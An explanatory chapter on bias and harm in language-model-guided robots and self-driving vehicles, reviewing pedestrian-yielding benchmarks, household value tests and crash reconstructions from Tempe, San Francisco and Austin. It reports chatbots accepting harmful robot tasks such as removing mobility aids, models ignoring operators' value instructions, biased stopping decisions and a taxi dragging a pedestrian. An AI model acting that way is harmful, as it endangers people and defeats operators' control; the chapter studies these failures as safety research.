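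They reply that planners should use methods that preserve privacy, which they leave as a task for further research. Brandão (2020) notes in *Fair navigation planning*, a shorter workshop version of the study, that detailed census data exist in some countries, although arguably only in privileged circumstances. Elsewhere, operators could add what they know about an area to the map. If that is impossible, the planner could aim for fairness between places.

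The objection is weaker for a drone that uses published totals for each neighbourhood than for a pavement robot, which would have to guess the age or disability of every passer-by. Fairness between places avoids the problem altogether, but it is a crude substitute. In the town with two districts, dividing flying time equally between them would give the sparse district nine times as much per resident as the dense one. It would also not help a minority whose members are spread across both districts.

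### Simulated people and real ones

A census records where people live, but they may be elsewhere when an earthquake strikes. At eleven in the morning many of Oxford's residents are at work or school, and in the summer many students have left the city. A search of the centre might then find far fewer young people than the simulation predicts. The Oxford calculation also counts everyone along the path as found. A real drone has to detect them, and if its detector misses children more often than adults, flying over both groups equally will not lead to equal numbers of rescues.

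Simulated bodies can also be wrong. In *Assistive VR Gym* (2020), researchers had people interact with simulated assistive robots through virtual reality. The participants' torso heights differed significantly from those of the simulated people used to train the robots. The researchers then trained revised robots with new distributions of torso heights and waist orientations that matched the participants better. A developer who had measured fairness only between the original simulated bodies would have compared groups that did not resemble the robot's actual users. An ordinary virtual-reality headset also cannot reproduce the pressure of a robot's arm, so participants may have no reason to object to a movement that would hurt them in reality.

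## Experiments on robots and vehicles guided by language models

A hand-written cost function contains only the terms an engineer put there. Many newer robots also rely on general-purpose models already trained on text and images from the internet. These include language models, which predict text, and vision-language models, which also take images as input. The models supply everyday knowledge that nobody had to program, such as where cups belong. They also contain associations between groups of people and trust, dirt or danger, which can affect how the robot treats someone.

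### How a general-purpose model controls a robot

In some robots the model only interprets instructions. It turns "tidy the kitchen" into a list of subtasks or a piece of program code, and conventional software does the rest. In others it chooses among actions that the robot can already perform. SayCan, a method from 2022, gives each action the score

*p*(action | prompt) × *p*(success | action, state of the robot).

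The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to a description of the action as a continuation of the prompt. The second is an estimate of whether the robot can complete the action from its current position. The robot performs the action with the highest combined score.

Suppose a hotel robot can carry luggage for a guest by the lift or a guest by the door. The language model gives these options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the robot has a 0.9 probability of succeeding at either. Multiplying these gives scores of 0.54 and 0.45, so the robot goes to the lift. If the prompt also mentions that the guest by the lift is deaf, and the model's probability for that option falls to 0.45, the score falls to about 0.41 and the robot goes to the door. This can happen without anyone writing a rule about deaf guests, because the model's probability depends on every word in the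 prompt, whether or not the word is relevant to luggage.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, describe several ways a word like "Chinese" can get into a robot's prompt. A guest may mention it in conversation, or a vision system may guess it, often wrongly. A staff member may send the robot to take an order from "the Chinese customer".

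Vision-language-action models output movements directly, such as the next position of a gripper, from camera images and an instruction. Developers usually start with a vision-language model and train it further on recordings of robots. Associations from the original training may survive this step, but engineers may not have a written prompt about the guest that they can search for the word "deaf".

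### Blocks with faces

In an early experiment, *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) audited published robot-arm software that used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, to relate commands to objects. Several robotics groups had adopted CLIP even though OpenAI had declared any deployed use out of scope in its documentation, partly because the model's performance varied so much with the categories people gave it.

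The audit tested the software in simulation, although the software's developers had also run it on a physical arm. In each trial, two blocks lay on a table, each covered with a passport-style photograph of a different person. The simulated arm received one of 62 commands, such as to pack the "doctor" block or the "criminal" block into a brown box. Across 1.3 million trials, it packed blocks with men's faces about 50 per cent of the time and blocks with women's faces about 40 per cent. The widest gap, between Asian men and Black women, was nearly 12 percentage points.

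These totals combine commands for which being packed less often is a disadvantage, such as those about doctors, with commands for which it is an advantage, such as those about criminals. They therefore show that faces influenced the arm, but not which groups were disadvantaged. Results for single commands are more informative. For example, the arm chose women as doctors significantly less often than men. The right response to most of the commands was to do nothing, because a photograph doesn't reveal anyone's profession or criminal record. Hundt and colleagues point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would therefore have outperformed the one they tested.

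### People described in words

Azeem and colleagues applied the SayCan method to more ordinary tasks, using GPT-3.5 and a small open model, Mistral 7B. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as one about how far a robot should stand from a German person, and compared the probabilities of the endings "close", "moderate" and "far". They repeated this with dozens of descriptions of people and with other tasks, such as those involving trust, rescue priority and security risk.

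GPT-3.5 gave low trust ratings to blind, mute and paralysed people as partners in a manufacturing task, and predicted that an autistic person would want the robot to stay far away. It predicted a dirty room when the occupant was described as a "gypsy", a word many Romani people consider a slur, but not when described as "Romani". Both words refer to the same people, so the difference must come from how others have used them.

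Mistral's probabilities varied less. The model gave "low" trust a probability of about 0.35 for almost everybody, which is close to an even split among three options, so a slight change in wording can decide which option is most likely. "Low" was the most likely option for Black, Brown and African American people and for several nationalities, but not for most other descriptions. A robot that always takes the most likely option would therefore treat people differently because of a difference of a few hundredths.

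Some differences would be defensible. Both models mostly gave low rescue priority to groups such as white or able-bodied people, which broadly agrees with evidence that disasters harm marginalised groups more. GPT-3.5 also favoured disabled guests when choosing whose luggage to carry. But when choosing whom to ask to carry a heavy box, it almost always picked a non-disabled person, whatever the other person's disability. It showed a similar preference when choosing someone to cook dinner. A deaf person can do both tasks, so the model was apparently responding to disability in general rather than to what the task required.

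The same paper tested four chatbots from December 2023 on harmful instructions for a robot. Copilot rated one harmful task acceptable, Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four accepted an instruction to take mobility aids away from their users, although nothing in the prompt indicated that the users had agreed. Wording again affected the ratings. Every chatbot rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

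Azeem and colleagues also counted it as a failure when a chatbot rated a harmful task as feasible. This is less convincing, because a robot arm can steal a purse, and rating the theft as feasible is not agreeing to do it. Each test ran only once, so the ranking of the four chatbots is uncertain. The cases in which a chatbot accepted a harmful task are still real failures. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the researchers want independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

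### Whether a car stops for a pedestrian

FairYield, a benchmark for models that might guide self-driving cars, tests decisions with a clearer right answer. Research on human drivers prompted Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) to write *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins found in 2015 that Black pedestrians in the United States waited 32 per cent longer than White pedestrians for a driver to let them cross.

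Yoldas and colleagues studied language models with a paired test they call "All Else Being Equal", which presents the same situation twice with only one trait of a person changed. They selected street photographs in which a single pedestrian was close to the car and about to cross, had a model describe each scene, and removed any mention of gender. This left 3,157 scenarios. They then added the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone or wealth, one at a time and in some combinations.

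For example, a scenario might describe a wet street, a car approaching at moderate speed and a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Two versions differ only in whether the pedestrian is described as a man or a woman. If the model would stop for the man but not for the woman, that difference in wording must be the cause. Photographs of two different people could not establish this, because the people would also differ in clothing, posture and position.

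One such pair does not show a consistent tendency, so the test needs thousands of pairs. The average gap can also understate how often the trait changes the decision. Suppose that in 100 scenarios a model stops for both pedestrians in 75, only for the man in 12, only for the woman in 5 and for neither in 8. It stops for the man in 87 per cent of scenarios and for the woman in 80 per cent, a gap of 7 points, but gender changes the decision in 17 scenarios.

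It is much harder to change one trait in a photograph without changing anything else. Yoldas and colleagues therefore devised a "Self-Consistency" test for vision-language models, based on 23,812 photographs. They first asked each model whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car had to stop for the pedestrian to cross safely, and kept the photographs for which the model answered yes to both. They then asked, in separate prompts, whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity and other traits were. If the model is consistent, its stopping decisions should not vary with its guesses about the pedestrian's traits.

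The table gives each model's median stop rate across groups, with an example of how the rate varied.

| Model | Input | Median stop rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | Text | About 70% | Woman 61%, no gender stated 92% |
| Llama-3.1 | Text | Almost 100% | Paralysed 95%, all other disability descriptions at least 99.6% |
| Mistral | Text | Almost 100% | Man 97%, woman 98% |
| GPT-4o | Text | Almost 100% | About half a point lower for Muslim, Christian and Sikh than for Jewish pedestrians |
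| Qwen-3-VL | Image | 30% | Man 28%, woman 35% |
| SPHINX | Image | 15% | White 10%, Black 20% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | Image | 8% | Fair skin 7%, dark skin 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Image | 1% | Indian 50%, most other ethnicities below 4% |

Only some of these results support the idea that the models inherit human drivers' biases. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped more often for people it labelled as fair-skinned, as the American field research would suggest, but SPHINX stopped twice as often for people it labelled as Black as for those it labelled as White. Qwen-3 disadvantaged women, while Qwen-3-VL favoured them, as did Mistral very slightly. The models respond to personal traits, but developers can't predict the direction of the bias from human drivers' behaviour, so they have to test each model.

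The most consistent result is that all four language models stopped less often for a pedestrian described as "paralysed", with Qwen-3 stopping in only 10 per cent of those scenarios. One possible explanation is that the word contradicts the rest of the description. If the text says that a paralysed person is walking into the road, the model may predict that nobody is going to cross. This would be a failure of reasoning more than a prejudice, but just as dangerous for a paralysed person crossing in a powered wheelchair. This explanation also doesn't account for Qwen-3's low stop rates for pedestrians described as non-speaking or as having ADHD.

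Lower stop rates make people wait longer. If each approaching car stops with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number of cars that pass before one stops is

(1 − *p*) / *p*.

This gives 0.09 cars at a stop rate of 92 per cent, 0.64 at 61 per cent and 9 at 10 per cent. The calculation assumes that each car's decision is independent, which suits human drivers because they differ from one another. Cars that run the same model may all respond to the same scene in the same way, so a pedestrian might have to wait until the scene changes. Yoldas and colleagues warn that people who wait too long become impatient and take risks.

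### How far the two tests can be trusted

The high stop rates of three language models are partly a result of the test. In every scenario the pedestrian was about to cross, so a model that always answered "stop" would score 100 per cent for every group, even though it would be useless for driving. The tests also recorded only whether "yes" or "no" was more probable. A word that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the recorded answer, but a larger drop from 0.99 to 0.60 does not. Models that look unbiased here could still treat groups differently when it is less obvious whether the pedestrian will cross.

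The image test is weaker, as Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge, because the surroundings may influence the result. If a model tends to label people in dim photographs as dark-skinned and also tends not to stop in dim photographs, a gap will appear even if skin tone has no effect. The 50 per cent figure for Indian pedestrians could also rest on very few photographs if LLaVA-NeXT rarely gave that label.

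The test could also hide bias because it discards every photograph in which the model fails to recognise that the pedestrian wants to cross. Suppose 100 people on foot and 100 wheelchair users want to cross, and the model recognises this for 90 and 60 of them, respectively. If the car then stops for half of those recognised, the measured stop rate would be 50 per cent for both groups, even though the car would stop for 45 people on foot and only 30 wheelchair users.

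### Whether mentioning a trait creates the effect

A paired test with text gives the model information that a car might not consider. Qwen-3 stopped in 92 per cent of scenarios when the text omitted gender, and less often when it identified the pedestrian as either a man or a woman. Part of the 31-point drop for women therefore comes from mentioning gender at all. Isolating the effect of being a woman requires comparing women with men, since both descriptions mention gender. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as an umbrella, would also show how much any extra sentence changes the answer.

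Qwen-3 had some of its highest stop rates for pedestrians described as "nondisabled" or "able-bodied", and its lowest for those described as "paralysed". All three descriptions refer to disability, so mentioning it is not enough on its own to explain these results. Mistral stopped less often when the text left out gender, so omitting a trait doesn't always benefit the pedestrian.

In the image test, the researchers asked about traits separately from stopping, so the question about traits can't have caused the differences. A model's descriptions can also include traits that nobody asked for. When Qwen-3-VL described the 3,346 photographs originally selected for the paired test, it mentioned that a pedestrian was male 203 times and female 55 times, although the prompt told it to refer to pedestrians only by the word "pedestrian". A car that passes such descriptions to a second model would pass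 on the trait too.

The wording of the main question also matters. LLaVA-NeXT first answered that the car had to stop for the pedestrian to cross safely, but when asked nearly the same question in different words, it almost never answered, for most groups, that the car should stop. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, tested five vision-language models for bias by gender, race, age and skin tone, and concluded that such tests need several formulations of each question. Even the least biased model scored 98 on a scale where 0 means no bias. When Azeem and colleagues asked models to choose between two people, they asked each question in both orders and averaged the probabilities, because a model may favour whoever comes first in the sentence.

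### Conflicts between values at home

A general-purpose model may also favour some interests over others regardless of who the people are. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 8,707 household scenes to measure this. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall and crying. The robot can mop the floor, which puts safety first, or try to comfort her.

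Language models wrote the scenes, based on details of real respondents to the World Values Survey in 64 countries. For each scene, the models proposed up to 17 actions and predicted how each person affected would react to them. The value behind an action came from these reactions, so that it reflected people's concerns and not just the wording of the action. An image generator then drew each scene from the robot's viewpoint. Automatic checks and a final manual review removed nearly half of the 16,000 original scenarios.

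Ten vision-language models used in robotics then chose an action for each scene. Han and colleagues converted the choices into Bradley-Terry scores, a method also used to rank chess players. If two values have scores *sᵢ* and *sⱼ*, the probability that the model prefers the first is

e^*sᵢ* / (e^*sᵢ* + e^*sⱼ*).

A one-point lead corresponds to winning 73 per cent of direct comparisons. Safety and accommodation (fitting in with people's routines) scored high across the models. Privacy and the protection of sensitive information scored low. No engineer had ranked these values, so a household robot that acted on the models' choices would have an indirect value that works against privacy.

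Instructions did little to change the preference. When the researchers told a model to prioritise the value it already favoured in a scene, it chose a suitable action in 65 to 80 per cent of cases. When they named a different value, it did so in only 13 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent for random choice. Misunderstanding explained only part of this, because even when a model could correctly identify which value an action served, it followed the instruction at most 29 per cent of the time. An operator who writes "put privacy first" in the prompt may therefore believe that the robot will prioritise privacy when its behaviour has hardly changed.

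Han and colleagues further trained one small model on part of the benchmark, which raised its success with conflicting instructions on new scenes from 18 to 78 per cent. On a different test, its accuracy rose only from 48 to 53.5 per cent. The trained model is better at following whichever value the prompt names, good or bad, which makes the choice of value deliberate.

The scenes are synthetic, and language models supplied both the imagined reactions and the value labels. The filters rejected actions that overlooked major safety concerns, so the scores measure preferences among options that were already reasonably safe. They do not show that privacy should have taken priority more often in these scenes. The failure to follow instructions is stronger evidence, because the researchers specified what counted as success in that case.

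### From an answer to a movement

In most of these experiments, a language model produced text without controlling a moving robot. Azeem and colleagues assumed that the robot could perform every action equally well, which removes the second factor from SayCan's formula. In a real hotel, the guest by the lift might still get help first because the robot is already there.

A car has other safeguards between the model's answer and the wheels. Suppose the model answers "drive on" when a pedestrian is 40 metres away, and a separate emergency brake stops the car at the last moment. The pedestrian is not hit, but is frightened and may step back onto the kerb. If the model answers differently for different pedestrians, some could therefore wait longer or be more frightened without being injured more often. The car's movements can also differ when the model's answers are the same, for instance if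 it stops three metres short of one person and one metre short of another.

This gap between words and movements is especially important for vision-language-action models, which can act without stating a choice. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) tested object-handling robot agents on 2,127 task variations, changing factors such as colour and camera viewpoint separately. The agents showed pronounced visual bias. A robot whose behaviour depends on an object's colour could plausibly also respond to the colour of someone's coat, though the study did not test responses to people. No published experiment seems to have examined how a physical robot controlled by a vision-language-action model behaves towards people who differ in only one trait. A first experiment could have an actor approach the robot repeatedly, with and without a white cane, while cameras record the robot's speed and its distance from the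 actor.

### Newer models and attempts at correction

Among the models tested so far, newer ones are not consistently fairer. Qwen-3 is newer than Llama-3.1 and Mistral but had by far the largest gaps of the language models in FairYield. GPT-4o, the largest model in that comparison, had very small gaps, but so did the much smaller Llama-3.1, except with paralysed pedestrians. GPT-3.5 and the chatbots of 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. A few thousand paired scenarios could show whether models released in late 2026, which are far more capable than any of these, stop equally often for everyone.

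Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing personal traits from the text before it reaches the model, because stop rates were higher on average when the text did not mention them. They did not test this. It would probably help Qwen-3 with gender, but Mistral stopped slightly less often without that information. A filter that deletes "woman" may leave "her handbag", which still reveals gender. It may also delete facts the car needs, such as that the pedestrian is blind. A text filter would not help with a model that receives the camera image directly.

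Training a model not to name traits is not a remedy either, because the traits can still affect its other answers. Refusals also prevented an audit of GPT-4o, which Yoldas and colleagues had to leave out of the image test because it would not state the ethnicity or gender of people in photographs.

Azeem and colleagues argue that forcing the same output for everyone would create new problems, because some differences in treatment are appropriate. A toddler needs less food than an adult, and a disabled person may need more of a robot's time. They also found that specific descriptions could lead to harmful answers that general ones did not. For example, a dirty room was associated with "trans woman" but not with "woman". A robot that lets people describe themselves more precisely might therefore treat some of them worse.

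Hundt and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify a correction, because however many harmful associations developers remove, there is always another group or command they have not tested. This objection is strong for a robot that accepts any instruction from anybody, but weaker for one with a narrow task. A car's developers, for example, could replace the language model's stopping decision with a fixed rule that the car stops for everyone who is about to cross. The model's associations about gender or religion would then not directly influence the decision, but if the model still estimated who was about to cross, they could influence that estimate.

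## Crash investigations and observations of robots in public

Investigators can often use a self-driving car's logs to reconstruct what it detected, predicted and did in each fraction of a second before a crash. Detailed reconstructions are public for crashes in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023. In both cases, engineering choices made for ordinary technical reasons combined to harm the person in the road.

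### The Tempe crash

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any marked crossing. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the impact in its final report.

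The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 kilometres an hour. The car could have stopped in about 40 metres within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The car was in the right-hand lane, and she was crossing from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
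|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

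The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object, usually a stationary one. When the class briefly stayed the same, the system assumed she would continue along the lane, the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle. Its predictions therefore switched between her standing still and moving along the road, while she was walking across it. Extending a straight line through her successive positions, the simplest method of prediction, would probably have shown several seconds earlier that she would enter the car's lane.

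The software also did not assign a goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians who were not near a marked crossing. It could predict that such a person would cross only from their measured speed and direction, and only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. In one passage the NTSB also attributes the wrong classifications to the absence of a crossing. Its description of the design supports a narrower claim, that the absence of a crossing explains why the software did not assign her the goal of crossing. The bicycle may have had more to do with the changing classifications.

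The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator during that second. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the system braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

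The delay probably mattered less than the wrong predictions before it. According to the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had started braking at once, within Uber's limits, it would still have reached that point at 50 to 56 kilometres an hour, because the braking force would have taken more than a second to build up. Under the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, it would have reached that point at about 36 kilometres an hour. These figures ignore the extra fraction of a second the pedestrian would have gained to walk clear.

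Volvo had equipped the car with an emergency brake that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

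### How the choices combined

The software could anticipate that a person would cross if she was at a marked crossing, or predict it from her movement if it consistently classified her as a pedestrian. This woman was not at a marked crossing, and the software did not classify her consistently. It recognised the danger so late that the situation became the kind of sudden emergency in which it did not brake. Uber had also removed the backup that might have compensated for this. Together, these parts of the system gave less protection to people who cross away from marked crossings, although none of them contained a rule against such people.

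The disadvantage affected a foreseeable group of people. Investigators counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists near the site in 24 hours, although a musical event may have raised the number. The nearest marked crossing was 116 metres away. Signs told people to use it, but the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road outside marked crossings, and the company trained them for such encounters. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone at Uber decided these pedestrians deserved less protection, so the tendency fits the definition of an indirect value, although Uber knowingly relied on the operator to deal with emergencies.

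The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier. The NTSB also found that the woman's crossing was unsafe and that methamphetamine may have impaired her judgement. These facts matter when assigning blame, but the car would have been running the same software if a sober person had pushed a bicycle across the road.

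After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and to consider that people might cross the road anywhere. It removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic emergency braking could stay enabled. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman at 88 metres and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but it was now testing at no more than 40 kilometres an hour, so this does not rule out an increase at 70.

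### The San Francisco crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise and General Motors commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent as an appendix. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the review and the analysis into one timeline. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, describes Exponent's analysis as heavily redacted and Exponent as known for working with defendants. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present events as favourably to Cruise as possible.

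The woman stepped onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal 7.9 seconds before the taxi hit her. Unlike Uber's car, the taxi classified her correctly. It predicted that she would leave its lane in time, and it more than doubled its speed while she was still in the lane. She did leave the lane, but oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the next one, in front of the Nissan. The taxi's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it compared those paths only with the taxi's own, so it did not detect the risk of the two colliding.

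The Nissan hit her at 35 kilometres an hour, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have just avoided her if it had braked when she landed, but it started braking about half a second later and hit her at 30 kilometres an hour. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps switching its standard of comparison between a highly capable robot and an ordinary driver, depending on which makes the taxi look better at each moment.

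What followed is less disputed. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath it. A twentieth of a second later it drove off again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

The subsystem that detected collisions also selected what the taxi did afterwards. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recall document, its choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the taxi would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. In this crash, the taxi's body hid much of the woman from the lidar sensors just before the impact, so the software tracked her position incorrectly. It registered a side collision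 instead of a frontal one and selected a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map data, which Cruise calls a contributing factor, kept the software from recognising this.

A camera on the taxi's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Remote assistants connected within 5 seconds, when the taxi was already moving. The taxi stopped because its left rear wheel was spinning on her leg at a different speed from the others, which the software mistook for a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to a passage quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was*. Without that mistake, the taxi might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

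The taxi was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Pulling over reduces the risk to following traffic and keeps the road clear, but it endangers anyone under the car. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick pullovers because the public had criticised its taxis for blocking streets. Here the rule put the flow of traffic ahead of a person's life, though presumably nobody at Cruise would have defended that priority.

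The recall supports the idea that the car's behavior reflected a consistent tendency, which one crash alone cannot establish. Cruise acknowledged in the recall that its taxis might wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was close to the ground in front of them. The NHTSA recorded that the defect affected 950 vehicles when it closed its inquiry. The defect put people who had already fallen or been knocked down at a disadvantage. It might also disadvantage small children, who are low to the ground too, but the published documents do not examine this. How the software classified the woman made no difference at this stage, because it responded to a collision with any non-vehicle as it would to one with a pedestrian. A better classifier would therefore not have prevented the dragging, though it might have prevented the crash in Tempe.

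Cruise updated the software. Koopman recommends more generally that after any detected collision, a car should locate every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, or wait for a remote assistant before it moves. Animals can be under a car too. In October 2025 a Waymo taxi in San Francisco killed a well-known shop cat called KitKat. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away.

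In October 2025, a cyclist in Jersey City collided with an Avride delivery robot that, he says, suddenly cut in front of him. He reported a concussion and a broken collarbone. Lee (2026), in the South Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun*, reports that the robot then tried to continue its delivery and that bystanders blocked it with their legs. Avride declined to discuss the details because of legal proceedings, but said that its vehicles are programmed to follow traffic and safety rules strictly. The company had stated on its website that the robot's ultrasonic sensors stop it at once for unexpected objects and that it never collides with people.

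### Pavement robots and disabled people

No public reconstructions as detailed as these exist for pavement robots, so the evidence is mainly what people saw. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street. A Starship delivery robot sat motionless on the kerb ramp she needed. In an account published by the National Center on Disability and Journalism, she wrote that the robot did not move as the walk signal ended, and that the traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She forced her wheelchair up the kerb beside the ramp. The disability rights advocate Haben Girma quotes her as saying that this causes a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway up (Girma, 2020).

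The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019) reports that the university paused the trial the same day. Another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said that one of the robots had blocked her on a pavement earlier that month, according to The Spoon's *Starship's Robots Pulled From University of Pittsburgh After Accessibility Incident*. Martines reported in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* that the robots returned that Friday. Starship had adjusted its software before the tests resumed, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

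The robots apparently waited on kerb ramps for a chance to cross. This is a natural place for a planner to choose, because a robot on wheels needs the ramp too and loses no time if it is already there. If a robot 55 centimetres wide stands in the middle of a ramp 1.2 metres wide, it leaves just over 30 centimetres on each side. Someone on foot loses a second stepping up the kerb next to it, but a wheelchair user has no way off the road and is left in front of traffic.

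Better detection of wheelchairs would not help if the robot responds to a nearby person by stopping. Engineers usually treat stopping as the safe option because a stationary robot can hardly run into anyone. Girma was walking with her guide dog when she met a robot. She hoped it would recognise a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed where it was.

Two complaints from one campus in one month suggest a recurring problem more than a random fault, but they don't show what the software was doing. The robot Ackerman encountered may have been waiting for a signal, lost its position, or detected her and stopped for her safety, and each would need a different repair.

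Similar reports have continued, though many contain little detail. Failure First's *Sidewalk Robots vs People Who Need Sidewalks* says that a Serve Robotics robot blocked a mobility-scooter user on a narrow pavement in West Hollywood in September 2025 because it failed to find a path around the person. The same page elsewhere calls the person a wheelchair user, so the report needs confirmation. Ardy Kassakhian, a councillor in Glendale, California, gives a more reliable, first-hand account in MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*. He saw a stand-off between a robot and an elderly person, and he also describes broken-down robots obstructing pavements that are not particularly wide. Starship, which supplies robots in Britain, replies in the same article that its machines are perfectly safe and that perceptions need to change.

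Safety and access are different matters, however. A robot that never touches anyone can still force a wheelchair user into the road or endanger people in traffic. In November 2026, a delivery robot in Estonia entered the road and caused a collision with a bus, injuring nine people, according to *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026).

### School buses and children

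All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo taxi in Georgia failed to do so properly. Waymo found a software problem that could make its cars slow or stop for a bus and then continue. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations. Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools.

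By December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 illegal passings that school year, CBS News reported in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The district told the NHTSA that one car passed a school bus only moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, according to The Robot Report.

It took longer to establish whether the update had worked. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* cites five further incidents in November as evidence that it had not, but some or all of them may have happened before the update, because the district reported them on 20 November, three days after the date Waymo gives for it. Two incidents in January 2026 are better evidence, because they followed both the update and the formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Koopman concluded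 in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty taxi in the 12 January incident was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. The software had stopped correctly, but a person overruled it. An evaluation of the car alone would have missed this error, so tests have to include the remote assistants and the wording of the questions the software sends them.

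Two days later, another incident involved a bus on a route for pupils with special needs. Some of these pupils may need longer to cross or may be less able to react to a car, which is a reason to take the problem seriously. But the incident isn't evidence that Waymo's cars treat disabled pupils worse than others, because one such bus could easily appear among more than 20 incidents by chance.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the incidents involved a collision and that he was confident the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Five human drivers did pass the same bus on 12 January, but one stop is not enough to establish how often human drivers or Waymo's cars break the rule.

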